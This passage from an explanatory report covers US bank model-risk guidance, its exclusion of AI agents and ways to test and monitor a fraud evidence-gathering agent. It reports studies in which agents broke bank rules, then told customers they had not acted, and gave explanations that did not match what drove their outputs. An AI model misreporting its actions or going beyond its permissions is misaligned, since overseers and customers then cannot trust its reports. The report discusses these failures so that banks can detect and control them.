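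In an account takeover, the person appealing may be the thief. Whoever changed the number on Reyes's account could call, pass the security questions again and complain convincingly about the blocked payment. The bank should confirm the appeal in person or through contact details that predate the suspicious change. The CFPB ordered Bank of America to let cardholders verify their identity at its branches, which is slow but hard for a thief in another country to do.

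Successful appeals also provide corrected labels, but a bank shouldn't use their number to estimate its error rate, because many wrongly blocked customers will pay another way or change banks instead of appealing. Those with the least time and money may be the least likely to appeal.

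## What bank model risk guidance covers

Appeals correct individual mistakes, but a bank has to test its software to learn how often it is wrong. Since 2011, US supervisors have published guidance on how banks should test and control their quantitative models. In April 2026 they replaced that guidance with a shorter document that covers the fraud classifiers that raise alerts but excludes AI agents. The closest equivalent for agents that investigate alerts is a framework that one agency wrote for its own examiners.

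### Model risk and the 2011 guidance

Model risk is the risk of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The US Federal Reserve described it in roughly those terms in SR 11-7, the guidance it developed with the OCC in 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. A fraud classifier is wrong if, for example, its training data omitted a common scam. A bank misuses the classifier if it trains it on card purchases and then runs it on instant transfers, even if every calculation is correct.

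SR 11-7 made validation a routine part of running a large bank. The 2011 text called for a review of each model at least once a year, according to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a comparison of the old and new guidance by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Banks also built inventories of every model, with details such as its purpose, owner and known limits.

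The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. Suppose a fraud classifier misses most scams against elderly customers. Its validator needs the skill to notice, the power to delay the launch, and a bonus that doesn't depend on the launch date. The 2011 guidance suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

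All this was expensive, and some banks did more than the agencies had intended. Another law firm's summary, Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), reports complaints that the guidance had become too prescriptive in practice, especially at community banks. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that it did not require annual model validation.

### What changed in April 2026

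The three agencies issued the replacement on 17 April. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is numbered SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, announces the same guidance.

The agencies now define a model as a complex method that draws on statistics, economics or finance to produce numerical estimates from data. The 2011 definition lacked the word "complex" and also covered methods based on mathematical theories. The new definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet total, and fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

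The definition of model risk is also narrower. In 2011 it covered adverse consequences in general, with financial loss as one example, but it now refers to "adverse financial consequences". If a classifier wrongly blocks a customer's rent payment, she may be in serious trouble while the bank loses almost nothing. A bank that took the new wording literally could ignore the harm to her when it ranks its models by risk. It would still have to obey consumer law, but its validators might have less reason to look for such harm.

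How closely a bank should examine a model depends on the model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and on exposure, which is how much the bank's decisions rely on the model. If the hypothetical firm were a bank, its fraud classifier would be highly material, because it scores a million transactions and exists to limit losses. A model that predicts how many analysts the fraud team needs next week might be immaterial. The bank could just keep a record of that model and check occasionally that it still works and that nobody has started using it for something more important.

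Validation still means examining a model's design, comparing its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitoring it as conditions change. But the agencies no longer set a schedule, and they say that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour rather than on the validator's place in the organisation. A data scientist on the fraud team could validate a colleague's classifier if she is objective enough. This is cheaper than maintaining a separate validation department, but she may find it hard to tell her colleague that his model doesn't work.

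The agencies also accept that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validating it, if the bank adds controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. Fraud teams are likely to need this exception because a new scam can spread before a bank can finish a full validation.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many complex models or do business beyond ordinary community banking. It does not cover merchants or non-bank payment companies, although many of them use the same kinds of fraud classifiers.

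Even the largest banks don't have to follow the guidance. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they reserve the power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. In effect, an examiner can't object to a skipped validation alone, but can object if it left the bank with a dangerously bad classifier.

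The agencies also withdrew their statement on anti-money-laundering models. That statement, the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021), explained how the 2011 principles related to systems that help banks comply with the Bank Secrecy Act. It let each bank decide whether a system was a model, but said that a simple tool that flags transactions on a single factor was not one. It also gave banks some flexibility to update their systems quickly and said they need not duplicate independent tests.

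No guidance specific to money laundering has replaced the 2021 statement. A statistical model that detects laundering now falls under the general guidance, as a fraud classifier does. The practical loss is probably small, because the statement never changed any legal duty, according to the NCUA's *Agencies Issue Statement and Request Information* (2021). But a compliance team that relied on the statement's examples can no longer cite it to an examiner.

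### Which parts of the fraud workflow are covered

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving." Other AI models are still covered. An evidence-gathering agent is both generative, because it produces new content such as text, and agentic, because it takes steps on its own.

| Component | Covered by the April guidance? | Why |
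|---|---|---|
| Fraud classifier | Yes | It uses statistics to estimate the probability of fraud |
| Rule that flags first orders above $500 | No, if someone simply chose the figure | It is a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it |
| The same rule, with a limit derived from a statistical study of losses | Unclear | The exclusion applies only if no such theory underlies the rule's design or use |
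| Score thresholds that set the review band | Probably, as part of how the bank uses the classifier | A sound model can still be risky if the bank misuses it |
| Evidence-gathering agent | No | The footnote excludes it |
| Separate software that updates probabilities from the agent's findings | Arguably | It is a statistical method that produces a number, although an agent supplies its inputs |

The last row describes a design like Liu and Wang's controller, which applied Bayes' rule outside the language model. If the agent itself writes "92% likely to be a takeover", the number comes from a system the guidance excludes. But if ordinary software calculates the same 92% from frequencies in past cases, the calculation appears to meet the agencies' definition of a model. A bank using the second design would then have more guidance to consider, even though its number is much easier to check.

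### What still applies to an agent

The footnote also says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that excluded AI tools are still subject to supervision, because the expectations that apply to the rest of the bank also apply to them. A bank should know who is responsible for its agent and what happens when the agent fails, as it would be expected to for a new payments system.

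The agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships also applies to banks that buy an agent from a supplier or rent the language model inside one. It covers the whole contract, from checking the supplier before signing to planning how to end it. A bank should find out, for example, whether the supplier can replace the language model without notice and which other companies see the customer data. The bank's legal duties to investigate disputed payments and report suspicious activity are the same whether a person or an agent gathers the evidence.

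Examiners were asking about AI within weeks of the new guidance. According to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, they asked about human oversight, suppliers and their subcontractors, plans for failures, and "kill switches" for turning a system off. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October the questions included whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

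### When an agent feeds or overrides a classifier

The boundary is hardest to apply when an agent and a classifier depend on each other. Suppose the hypothetical firm adds a second classifier that rescores each alert after the agent finishes. One of its inputs is the agent's yes-or-no answer to "Do the bank's records contradict what the customer or a caller said?"

The agent answers yes for 60% of the 800 frauds and 5% of the 4,995 false alarms, which is 480 frauds and about 250 false alarms. An alert with a yes therefore has a 66% chance of being fraud. If this is its only input, the classifier learns to score those alerts at 66%. Then the supplier updates the language model, and the agent starts to answer yes for 15% of false alarms, while still answering yes for 60% of frauds. An alert with a yes now has only a 39% chance of being fraud, but the classifier still scores it at 66%. Because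 the classifier itself hasn't changed, a validator who checks only its code and original test results will find nothing wrong.

The guidance excludes the agent but covers the second classifier, which takes the agent's answers as inputs. The agencies count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its inherent risk, and they include a critical assessment of inputs in model testing. A bank that follows the guidance for the classifier therefore has to assess how reliable the agent's answers are.

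An agent can also influence a classifier through the classifier's training data, which is easier to miss. If the agent's case files lead analysts to release a certain type of mule payment by mistake, the next classifier learns from the wrong labels to score such payments lower. Fewer of them then become alerts, which makes the mistake harder to find. The classifier's owner may not know that the agent contributed, because no software connects the two directly.

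Overriding a classifier causes a different problem, because the bank then has to test both the classifier and the agent. In Shuster and colleagues' borderline experiment, an agent's verdict replaced the classifier's label on the 1,500 transactions closest to the threshold. If a bank did this with live payments and then tested only the classifier, it would be measuring labels it no longer acts on. If it tested only the final decisions, good results from either the agent or the classifier could hide the other's failures. The bank needs to keep the classifier's original score and label, and the agent's verdict, for each payment.

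It is unclear whether the agencies would treat such an override as part of the classifier. They mention "overlays", or adjustments to a model's output, as one response when a model stops performing as expected. An agent that changes the classifier's answer resembles an overlay, but it makes changes case by case and may reason differently each time. The 2011 guidance covered how to analyse overrides, but according to Orrick, the agencies dropped that discussion. This is unfortunate because agents could make overrides far more common.

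Two components that the April guidance excludes can make a decision together. In the earlier hypothetical example, a payments team releases any payment whose case file contains the phrase "probably genuine". The guidance doesn't cover the agent, because it is generative AI, or the release rule, because it is fixed, but together they can release a $4,800 payment to a thief.

A bank can manage all these cases without settling the definitions by listing the agent as a dependency in the classifier's inventory entry and retesting the classifier whenever the agent, its prompt or its language model changes. The agencies already recommend assessing how models interact and whether they rely on the same data. Extending that to an agent would take little extra paperwork, though retesting could be a lot of work if the supplier updates the language model often.

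### The promised request for information

When the OCC announced the April guidance, it said the agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request imposes no rules but usually comes before them. It would also give banks their first formal chance to comment, because the agencies adopted the April guidance without consulting the public.

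Reuters still described the request as a plan in mid-June, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December, so there are no questions or replies to examine yet. An earlier request gives some idea of what they might ask. In March 2021, five federal agencies asked how financial institutions used AI, including for fraud prevention, what controls they had and what difficulties they faced, according to RegReport's *Agencies' RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention, underwriting* (2021). Any answers about fraud would have concerned classifiers, since banks did not yet have language-model agents.

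### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November, without waiting for the request, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. Following a recent executive order, the agency now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", which does not mean that a system is smarter than people. The OCC (2026) lists fraud detection among the uses covered and says in a footnote that the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance does not cover.

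The November framework sorts systems by what could go wrong, rather than mostly by the method they use, as the April guidance does. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By this standard, the rule that releases "probably genuine" payments deserves much more scrutiny than an agent that writes a case file for an analyst.

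Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes several items that bear directly on a fraud agent:

- Before launch, a bank may record what the agent is for, what data it can read, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The permission table for the Reyes alert would supply much of this.
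- Human-in-the-loop control means that a person approves an output before anyone uses it. Human-on-the-loop control means that a person monitors the system and has a practical ability to intervene. A bank that lets an agent close alerts under supervision has moved from the first to the second.
- Monitoring may cover rare failures that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This matters for agents like the one Fu and colleagues tested, which produced good evidence in most cases and almost none in a few.
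- Some model risk principles may be useful for agents, but banks may adapt the frequency and independence of the work to systems that change often or give different answers to the same question.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. Banks still have good reason to read it, because their examiners may be using it.

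The framework is for OCC examiners, so it doesn't directly help a bank that another agency supervises. Many of those banks may face similar questions from state examiners. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners.

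### The UK, Canada and Singapore

Supervisors in these three countries include AI in their risk guidance instead of setting agents aside.

| | Main document | Firms covered | Would it cover an evidence-gathering agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, in effect since May 2024 | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital | Probably, because a model's output can be qualitative |
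| Canada | Guideline E-23 from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, in effect from May 2027 | All federally regulated financial institutions | Probably, because the definition includes AI methods and does not require a numerical result |
| Singapore | Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines on AI risk, as proposed in November 2025 | All financial institutions | Yes, because the proposal names AI agents |

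The UK and Canada treat AI as part of model risk. In the US, even without the footnote, a bank could have argued that an agent is not a model because it produces text instead of a quantitative estimate. That argument would be weaker in the UK, where SS1/23 also asks banks to consider applying its principles to complex, material rules that don't count as models.

Singapore's proposal deals with AI separately. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one on its impact, its complexity, and how much the firm relies on it. The reliance rating would differ between an agent that collects facts and one that closes alerts, even if both used the same language model.

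The UK guidance excludes many smaller banks because they do not have permission to use their own capital models. But if a large bank used the same fraud agent in New York and London, model guidance could cover the agent only in London. Running two sets of controls for the same software would be awkward, so the bank may well apply the UK standard in both cities.

### Room to adapt or a gap

The US exclusion can be read as giving banks room to work out suitable controls. The 2011 approach suited a classifier that a bank built itself and left unchanged for a year. A language model may change several times a year, give different answers to the same alert, and work in ways that neither the bank nor its supplier can fully explain. If the agencies had included agents in April, examiners might have asked for documents that nobody could write truthfully. Some banks had turned the flexible 2011 text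 into a rigid checklist, so it was reasonable to worry that they would do it again.

The other reading is that the agencies failed to give advice where banks most needed it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers have to sort out many concerns about agentic AI for themselves. Large banks have staff for this, but a community bank that buys an agent may have only its supplier to ask. The exclusion also creates an odd incentive, because a bank could move its fraud classification outside the guidance by replacing its classifier with a language model that does the same job but is harder to test.

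Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for checking that these systems operate safely. He may be right, but a bank still wouldn't know from this which answers its examiner will accept.

From April to October, the second reading was more convincing, because examiners were asking detailed questions and banks had no federal document that showed what a good answer looked like. The OCC's framework has since supplied much of what was missing for the banks it supervises. It also suggests that excluding agents from the April guidance was defensible, since a framework organised around consequences suits agents better than a definition built around quantitative estimates. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not appear to have published an equivalent, so their banks have less information about what examiners expect.

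The position could change again. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

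In the meantime, a bank can use the parts of the 2011 approach that clearly fit an agent. It can name an owner, write down what the agent is for, add it to an inventory, and have someone who didn't build it try to show that it fails. The bank can take these steps whether or not the agent counts as a model. They would cost far less than one large missed fraud and would give the bank something to show an examiner from any agency.

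## Validating and monitoring an evidence-gathering agent

To find out where its agent fails, a bank can reuse much of what it does for fraud classifiers. But *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that periodic validation assumes a model's outputs stay stable between reviews. An agent's outputs can change from one run to the next or whenever the supplier updates the language model.

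The agent's output is also harder to check. A validator can compare a fraud score of 0.3 with what happened to payments that scored 0.3, but a case file might contain 25 facts, a summary and a suggested next step, and only one of these might be wrong. Each query also depends on earlier results. The Reyes agent looked for logins on the old phone only because it had found that the phone number had changed. An agent that has to make three such choices, and gets each right 90% of the time, reaches the decisive record in about 73% of cases, even if every tool works.

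### What carries over from fraud models

| Element of practice | Does it transfer? | What the bank does for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Unchanged | Names the alert types the agent handles and the decisions its file may inform |
| Data quality | With adaptation | Tests live lookups, including stale, empty and failed ones, as well as stored data |
| Conceptual soundness | Mostly fails | Examines the software around the model and relies on tests for the rest |
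| Outcomes analysis | With adaptation | Compares the file with a careful investigation, and the decision with what happened |
| Benchmarking | Unchanged | Compares the agent with simpler methods, including a fixed script |
| Drift monitoring | With adaptation | Reruns a frozen set of cases and watches live results |
| Independent challenge | Unchanged | Has someone outside the project try to make the agent fail |
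| Vendor review | With adaptation | Tests its own configuration and gets notice of model changes |
| Change control | A fixed schedule fails | Retests whenever any part of the system changes |

Conceptual soundness is the part of model validation that is hardest to apply to agents. A validator can examine why a classifier scores a payment higher when nine strangers have paid the same account, and judge whether the reason makes sense. An agent will explain its own output fluently, but Gabani cites research in which language models' explanations of their outputs differed sharply from independent measurements of which inputs mattered.

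The validator can still examine the design around the model, and may find faults before running any tests. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four language models as customer-service agents in a simulated bank. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, which tools it can call and who checks its actions. In all five harnesses tested, the agents handled only 67% to 71% of loan-withdrawal cases correctly, mostly because they miscounted the days since the customer had signed. If a fraud agent must work out whether a phone number changed "in the last 30 days", the validator should ask for ordinary software to count the days.

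The bank can't delegate the independent challenge to another copy of the same model. Tsegai and colleagues tested one design that reviewed its own verdicts, and it corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct verdicts into wrong ones. Huyut had better results with a separate copy that checked each action against the bank's manual before the action took effect. Rule-breaking fell from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases, with no increase in wrongful refusals. But the reviewer didn't reduce rule-breaking on loan withdrawals, probably because it miscounted the days too. A second copy can be a useful control, but someone still has to test the two together.

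### Testing the case file

| Test | Metric | How the bank checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent consulted the required sources | Share of files in which every required query completed with the right identifier | Software reads the gateway log |
| Facts match source records | Share of facts that match, and share of files with no mismatch | Software repeats each query against a saved copy of the data |
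| Citations support claims | Share of summary sentences that the cited entries support | People read a sample |
| The summary includes contrary evidence | Share of the important facts against the agent's conclusion that reach the summary | Analysts list those facts beforehand |
| Repeat runs agree | Share of decisive facts that appear in all of five runs | Software compares the files |
| The agent respects its permissions | Calls outside the action scope, both attempted and completed | Software reads the gateway log |

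The bank should use software to run three of these tests on every file. The other three need people to decide which facts matter or what a sentence means, so they work best on a fixed set of test cases. Two experienced analysts could each investigate 200 closed alerts without seeing the agent's work and list the facts that decided each one. At an hour per alert, this would take 400 hours, which is expensive, but the bank can reuse the lists to test every later version of the agent.

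Most summaries can contain an unsupported sentence even when most sentences are supported. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, 88% of the full system's sentences were supported. At that rate, a ten-sentence summary has a 72% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence, if errors are independent.

Pairs of nearly identical cases are a good way to test whether the agent gives contrary evidence enough weight. Huyut's cases included loan agreements signed 13, 14 and 15 days earlier, so a difference of one day could change the right answer. A bank could copy the Reyes case and delete the two logins on the old phone. If the agent still concludes that an account takeover is probable, it isn't giving the logins enough weight.

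Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure agreement between runs in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models five times on each task. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, its consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent scores 0.04 if it succeeds in three of the five runs, and 1 if it succeeds in all five or fails all five, so a bank has to read consistency alongside accuracy. Even the strongest models had low consistency. They tended to choose similar actions in a different order from run to run, which matters little for a fraud file unless the agent reaches a cap before running the important query.

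Engineers often try to make runs repeatable by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely next word. In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), two small models gave identical answers every time on financial tasks at temperature zero, but at 0.2, answers that drew on retrieved documents were 25% to 75% consistent. Rabanser and colleagues still saw variation at zero, which they attribute to causes such as how servers group requests when busy, and some models don't offer the setting. A bank therefore has to measure repeatability on the model and servers it will use.

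Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail at random and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but several did noticeably worse with the reworded instructions. Call-centre staff write notes differently, so a bank should reword the notes in its test cases and check that the agent still finds the same facts.

To check whether the agent stayed within its permissions, the bank needs to read the log of the agent's actions and ignore what the agent says it did. In 26% of the rule violations in Huyut's simulation, the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not, so a reviewer who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

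The test cases also have to be hard enough, because a fraud agent that passes all of them may only have been given easy ones. In Huyut's first pilot, which had a short manual and simple requests, agents handled at least 97% of cases correctly under every harness. The date errors appeared only after Huyut lengthened the manual and had customers give calendar dates instead of a number of days.

### How small errors add up

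Suppose 2% of the facts in an agent's files are wrong. If a file contains 25 facts and the errors are independent, the chance that it has at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. At the hypothetical firm, that is roughly 2,300 of the 5,795 files. For 95% of files to have no errors, the agent could get at most about one fact in 490 wrong.

Many of these errors will be harmless, such as a login time that is off by a minute. If one error in ten could change the analyst's decision, about 5% of files, or roughly 280 at the firm, contain such an error.

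Errors may also cluster in a single file, because an agent that matches the wrong customer may get all 25 facts wrong. If every error were of this kind, the same 2% rate would affect only 116 files, but each would be worthless. The bank should therefore report errors per fact, errors per file and the share of errors that could change a decision.

Some failures should not be averaged with an agent's other results. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose first author is a former acting head of the OCC, proposes a standard record of what a bank has shown about each agent. Its example for a money-laundering alert agent includes "floors", conditions the agent must meet however well it does elsewhere. One floor is that the agent invents no facts. That is the right aim, but no test can prove that an agent never invents facts.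 A bank can only show that it invented none in a given number of files. Nobody has yet reported whether such records predict failures in use.

### A trial in three stages

The bank can begin by replaying closed cases whose outcomes it knows, such as 300 confirmed frauds and 300 false alarms. The replay needs more than the old case files, because the agent may ask for records that the original analyst never opened. Tsegai and colleagues solved this problem for computer-security alerts by feeding four days of recorded logs into a working monitoring system that the agents could search. They stored the right answers elsewhere.

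A bank will find this harder, because many of its systems overwrite old values. If the customer profile holds only the current phone number, nobody can replay the search for Reyes's changed number, so the bank may have to save snapshots for several months before it can test properly. The snapshots must also exclude anything that arrived after the alert. For example, if the alert was raised on Wednesday, a complaint about the payee on Friday would reveal the answer.

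The known outcomes need checking too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular test of agents because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24. A bank's closed alerts could easily contain mistakes, since busy analysts decided them.

In the next stage, the agent runs silently on live alerts while analysts work as usual without seeing its files. The bank learns whether files are ready in time, how often the agent reaches its caps and what it does when a system is down. When the agent and the analyst disagree, a senior analyst investigates without knowing who concluded what. She should also check some cases where they agree, since both may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores that an agent must reach before it leaves a pilot. The bank should set these minimums before it sees any results, because afterwards there will be pressure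 to accept whatever the agent scored.

Finally, the bank randomly assigns alerts to analysts with or without the agent's file. It also needs a third group that gets a file produced by a fixed script. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) explains why for agents that help banks validate models. If a bank compares such an agent only with manual work, the agent gets credit for gains that come from having digital records and running standard tests. Much of a fraud agent's apparent benefit could likewise come from having six systems' records on one page.

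The earlier calculation assumed that the share of frauds caught would rise from 49% to 59%. Detecting that rise with three groups would take about 8,500 alerts. Alerts on the same customer or payee should go to the same group, because otherwise an analyst could use the file on one alert to decide another. Analysts may also pick up habits from the agent's files, such as checking the old phone, and use them on alerts without a file. That would make the agent look less useful than it is.

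The table shows what the results might look like for 1,000 alerts, of which 138 are fraud. All the figures are invented. Each payment is $500, a wrong block costs $60, staff time costs $45 an hour, and an escalation takes ten minutes of a senior analyst's time. The agent's running costs are small enough to ignore.

| | Frauds missed | Genuine payments blocked | Minutes per alert | Escalations | Total cost |
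|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 62 | 172 | 0 | 0 | $41,320 |
| Analyst without a file | 70 | 103 | 20 | 60 | $56,630 |
| Analyst with the script's file | 66 | 100 | 14 | 50 | $49,875 |
| Analyst with the agent's file | 58 | 95 | 12.5 | 40 | $44,375 |

If a bank compared only the group with no file and the group with the agent's file, it would credit the agent with saving $12,255, but the script alone saves $6,755 of that. The cheapest option is to have no analysts and let the classifier block every payment that scores above a fixed threshold. With these error rates, analysts using the agent's file are the better choice only if the average payment is above about $1,260.

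The bank doesn't need a separate group for the classifier row, because it can apply a cut-off to the scores it already has. It must still find out which payments were fraudulent, including those that analysts blocked, so it has to investigate a random sample of blocked payments.

### What a clean sample can prove

After the trial, the bank should keep investigating a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose software closes 3,000 alerts automatically, as in the earlier example, and investigators check 300 of them and find no fraud. The usual 95% upper bound is the highest fraud rate at which a sample of this size would still have a 5% chance of containing no fraud. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1.0%. Dividing three by the sample size gives approximately the same result.

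An upper bound of 1% is consistent with as many as 28 frauds among the 3,000 alerts. (The figure is slightly below 30 because the sample covers a tenth of the alerts.) If there were 10 frauds, as in the earlier example, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 35% of the time. Automatic closure saved 1,000 hours, worth $45,000 at $45 an hour, but 28 frauds averaging more than about $1,600 each would cost more than that.

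The calculation also assumes that investigators recognise every fraud they see. If they caught only half, as the merchant's analysts did, the upper bound would double to 2%. A sample check therefore has to be more thorough than an ordinary review, and should usually include a call to the customer.

Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean investigations. At 300 a month, that would take ten months, and the agent would have to stay the same throughout, because results from an old version are weak evidence about a new one. The example record from Hsu and colleagues expires after one month, or sooner if anything important changes. So a bank can rarely prove by random sampling alone that an agent's current version almost never lets a fraud through. The bank can reduce the possible damage by limiting the size of payments that software may release. It can also sample riskier closures more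 heavily, as long as it corrects for this when estimating the overall rate.

Sampling is much more informative for alerts that analysts close themselves, because analysts miss more fraud. If the firm's analysts performed like the merchant's, about 400 of the 4,800 payments they released would be fraudulent, and a sample of 300 would contain about 25 of those. That is enough to show within a month or two whether something has gone badly wrong.

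### Labels that the agent has influenced

A bank can underestimate its agent's error rate if it assumes analysts' dispositions are correct. For example, if the agent's verdict is wrong in 10% of cases and analysts accept 80% of those wrong verdicts, the bank will measure an error rate of only 2%.

The next fraud classifier is also trained on those dispositions, and it can lose many correct labels. Suppose 100 payments to mule accounts fall in the review band. Analysts working alone would block 50, but with the agent's files making these payments look innocent, they block only 30. If victims complain about half of the released payments and those are relabelled as fraud, the classifier learns from 65 labelled frauds, compared with 75 without the agent. If victims complain about only a tenth, as might happen with a scam they are slow to recognise, it learns from 37 instead of 55. The remaining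 frauds enter the training data as genuine payments.

No published fraud study appears to have measured the size of this effect, but several precautions are easy enough to take anyway. The simplest is to record how the bank arrived at each label: from a customer's complaint, a full investigation, an analyst's decision with the agent's file, or an analyst's decision without it. The bank can then train one classifier on all the labels and another without those the agent may have influenced, and compare the two.

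That comparison needs labels that the agent can't have affected, which blind review can provide. A second analyst investigates a closed alert without seeing the agent's summary or the first analyst's decision. She has to run her own searches, because the agent also chose which records went into the file. If the firm gives analysts no file for 5% of alerts, as suggested earlier, those 290 alerts will include about 40 frauds. That is too few to train a classifier on, but over several months they add up to a useful test set.

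Blind review of alerts can't reveal a type of fraud that no longer raises alerts, so the bank also needs to keep adding randomly selected low-scoring payments to the queue. Most of these investigations will find nothing, which will tempt managers to cut them.

### Retesting after a change

*Recursive Governance* (2026) argues that an agent's real computation includes its tools, its document collections and the software that coordinates them, as well as the language model. Test results support this. Tsegai and colleagues ran their AIDA system with five openly available models, giving each the same instructions. The system's F1 score ranged from 0.10 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.95 with Qwen3.5 9B, which also scored higher than a model 13 times its size.

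Changing the harness can also affect an agent's accuracy. In Huyut's simulation, the model qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly with a reviewer, but only 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt. It ranked first of the four models in one arrangement and last in the other. For another model, the harness made no detectable difference. The evidence that models differ in this way fell just short of statistical significance, but a bank can't know in advance whether changing the harness will affect its model.

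Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the whole deployment as the thing to test: the model version, harness, tools, credentials, operating environment and responsible owner. A supplier's test results are useful background, but they come from a different configuration.

The amount of retesting can depend on the change:

- After a new model version or harness, the bank replays the full set of closed cases and runs the agent silently for a while.
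- After a change to the prompt or a tool's description, it replays a smaller set, several times per case.
- After a new tool or wider access, it repeats the permission tests and checks what the agent can now do in combination with other software.
- After a change to one of the bank's own systems, such as new call-centre software, it rechecks facts from that system.
- Before adding a new type of alert, it runs a new trial.

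The contract should specify the exact model version, require notice before it changes, and keep the old version available while the bank tests the new one. Some suppliers won't agree to this, in which case the bank's best protection is to rerun the agent every night on a fixed set of perhaps 100 closed cases with saved data.

The frozen set also helps the bank work out why results have changed. Its data never change, so a worse score beyond the normal variation between runs means the agent has changed. If the frozen score holds steady while live results get worse, either criminals' methods or one of the bank's systems has probably changed. The bank should regularly add recent cases to its tests, since an agent can miss new kinds of fraud while still passing older tests. Research offers little guidance on drift. Only one of the 18 fraud sources in Gabani's survey focused on it.

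Some warning signs appear before any outcomes are known. In Tsegai and colleagues' tests of five common designs, 211 of the 602 missed attacks came from investigations in which no search returned a record. A rising share of fraud files with only empty searches therefore deserves attention. Token use is a poor signal for a single case because it varies so much among normal cases. In Fu and colleagues' cryptocurrency investigations, GPT-6 Astra used about 90,000 tokens on one case and 7.1 million on another. A shift in median token use for one type of alert is more informative.

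### When to pause the agent

Gabani recommends linking drift alarms to specific actions instead of just plotting them on a dashboard. The thresholds below are examples that a bank would need to adjust.

| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| The agent completes one call outside its action scope | Revoke its credentials |
| An invented fact changes a decision | Hide all summaries and show only the source records |
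| The supplier changes the model without notice, or the frozen set gets clearly worse | Replace the agent's files with the script's |
| A required query fails in more than 2% of a day's files | Have analysts check that source by hand |
| A weekly sample of 500 facts contains 16 or more errors | Find the cause within a day, and hide summaries until then |
| Analysts catch clearly fewer frauds with the file than without it | Stop providing files for that type of alert |
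| Analysts notice fewer than a quarter of planted mistakes | Show the evidence first and the summary only after a provisional decision |

If the alarm threshold is too sensitive, it will cause so many false alarms that people learn to ignore them, much as analysts do with fraud alerts. If 2% of facts are normally wrong, a weekly sample of 500 will contain 10 errors on average. An alarm set at 16 errors would then go off by chance in about 5% of weeks, or two or three times a year. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the alarm would go off in about 84% of weeks. These figures assume that each fact comes from a different file, because errors within a file may be related.

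The last trigger in the table concerns the analysts, but it also affects how the agent should be tested. Hsu and colleagues would classify an agent by how people use it, regardless of its settings. If analysts approve an agent's files within seconds, the agent therefore needs the stricter tests meant for agents that make decisions.

If the agent saves 7.5 minutes per alert, working the firm's whole queue without it would take about 720 extra hours, so managers will hesitate to pause it. Most of the responses in the table therefore stop only part of the agent's work. The fixed script can keep running the required queries, and analysts lose only the follow-up searches and the summary.

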